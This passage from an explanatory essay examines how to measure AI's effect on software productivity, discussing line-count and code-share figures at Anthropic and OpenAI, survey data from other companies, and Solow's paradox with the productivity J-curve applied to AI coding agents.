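None of these figures measures releases, features in use or failures. The number of lines merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so AI very probably caused most of the rise. But Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. Its staff's estimate is half that figure, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

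Shares of AI-written code also depend on the definition. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive and put the share of merged lines at about 50%. The share came closer to 90% only when it included scripts that people run once. The 80% in The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* comes from an interview that described models becoming able to do about 80% of typical engineering tasks, up from 20%. That figure refers to what the models can do, not to who wrote the code.

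To estimate the amount of work from outside OpenAI, Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes represented more than 24 hours of work. This measure is more informative than a line count, because wordy code doesn't necessarily take an expert longer to reproduce. But it still depends on the models' estimates, and a change merged on Friday may contain a week's work.

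Other companies are well behind. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code in the first quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. Even if the AI companies close the gap, the rest of the industry may take years to follow.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

Computers also spread long before their benefits appeared in economic data. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth in the United States picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists attribute much of the increase to information technology.

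Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company has to train people, redesign procedures and build new systems before a broadly useful technology pays off. Statisticians count the cost of this work but miss much of what it creates, so measured productivity falls or stagnates at first. It rises later, when the company benefits from the earlier work, and a graph of it looks roughly like the letter J.

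Suppose the garden shop finishes 24 features a quarter. With agents it could finish 30, but it spends 30% of its hours building better tests and an automated deployment system, so it finishes 21. Its measured productivity falls by an eighth, although the tests and deployment system are valuable. A year later, with both in place, it finishes 40 features a quarter.

The J-curve predicts that, in AI coding, finished work will catch up with code as companies rebuild their later stages, and that the companies that invest most in tests and deployment will eventually gain most. Some evidence fits this prediction. Spotify and Anthropic both rebuilt such systems as their merges increased, and DORA found that teams with quick feedback benefited more from AI. Chen and Stratton's estimate for finished tasks also rose between August and November, but better models alone could have caused that.

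Other evidence suggests that the gains come from better models. If they came from learning and reorganisation, they should grow even while the tool stays the same, but the gains among early autocomplete users did not. However, that result covers individual developers' commits over several months, while the J-curve describes whole organisations over years.

Without a deadline, people can use the theory to explain away any disappointing result. The theory would lose support if companies that finished rebuilding their tests, review and deployment two years ago still got only small increases in finished work from large increases in code, or if companies that had changed nothing gained just as much as soon as each new model appeared. Agents have been widely available only since early 2025, so few companies have had time to produce either result. AI may also shorten the delay, because agents can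 write many of the tests and deployment files the change requires.
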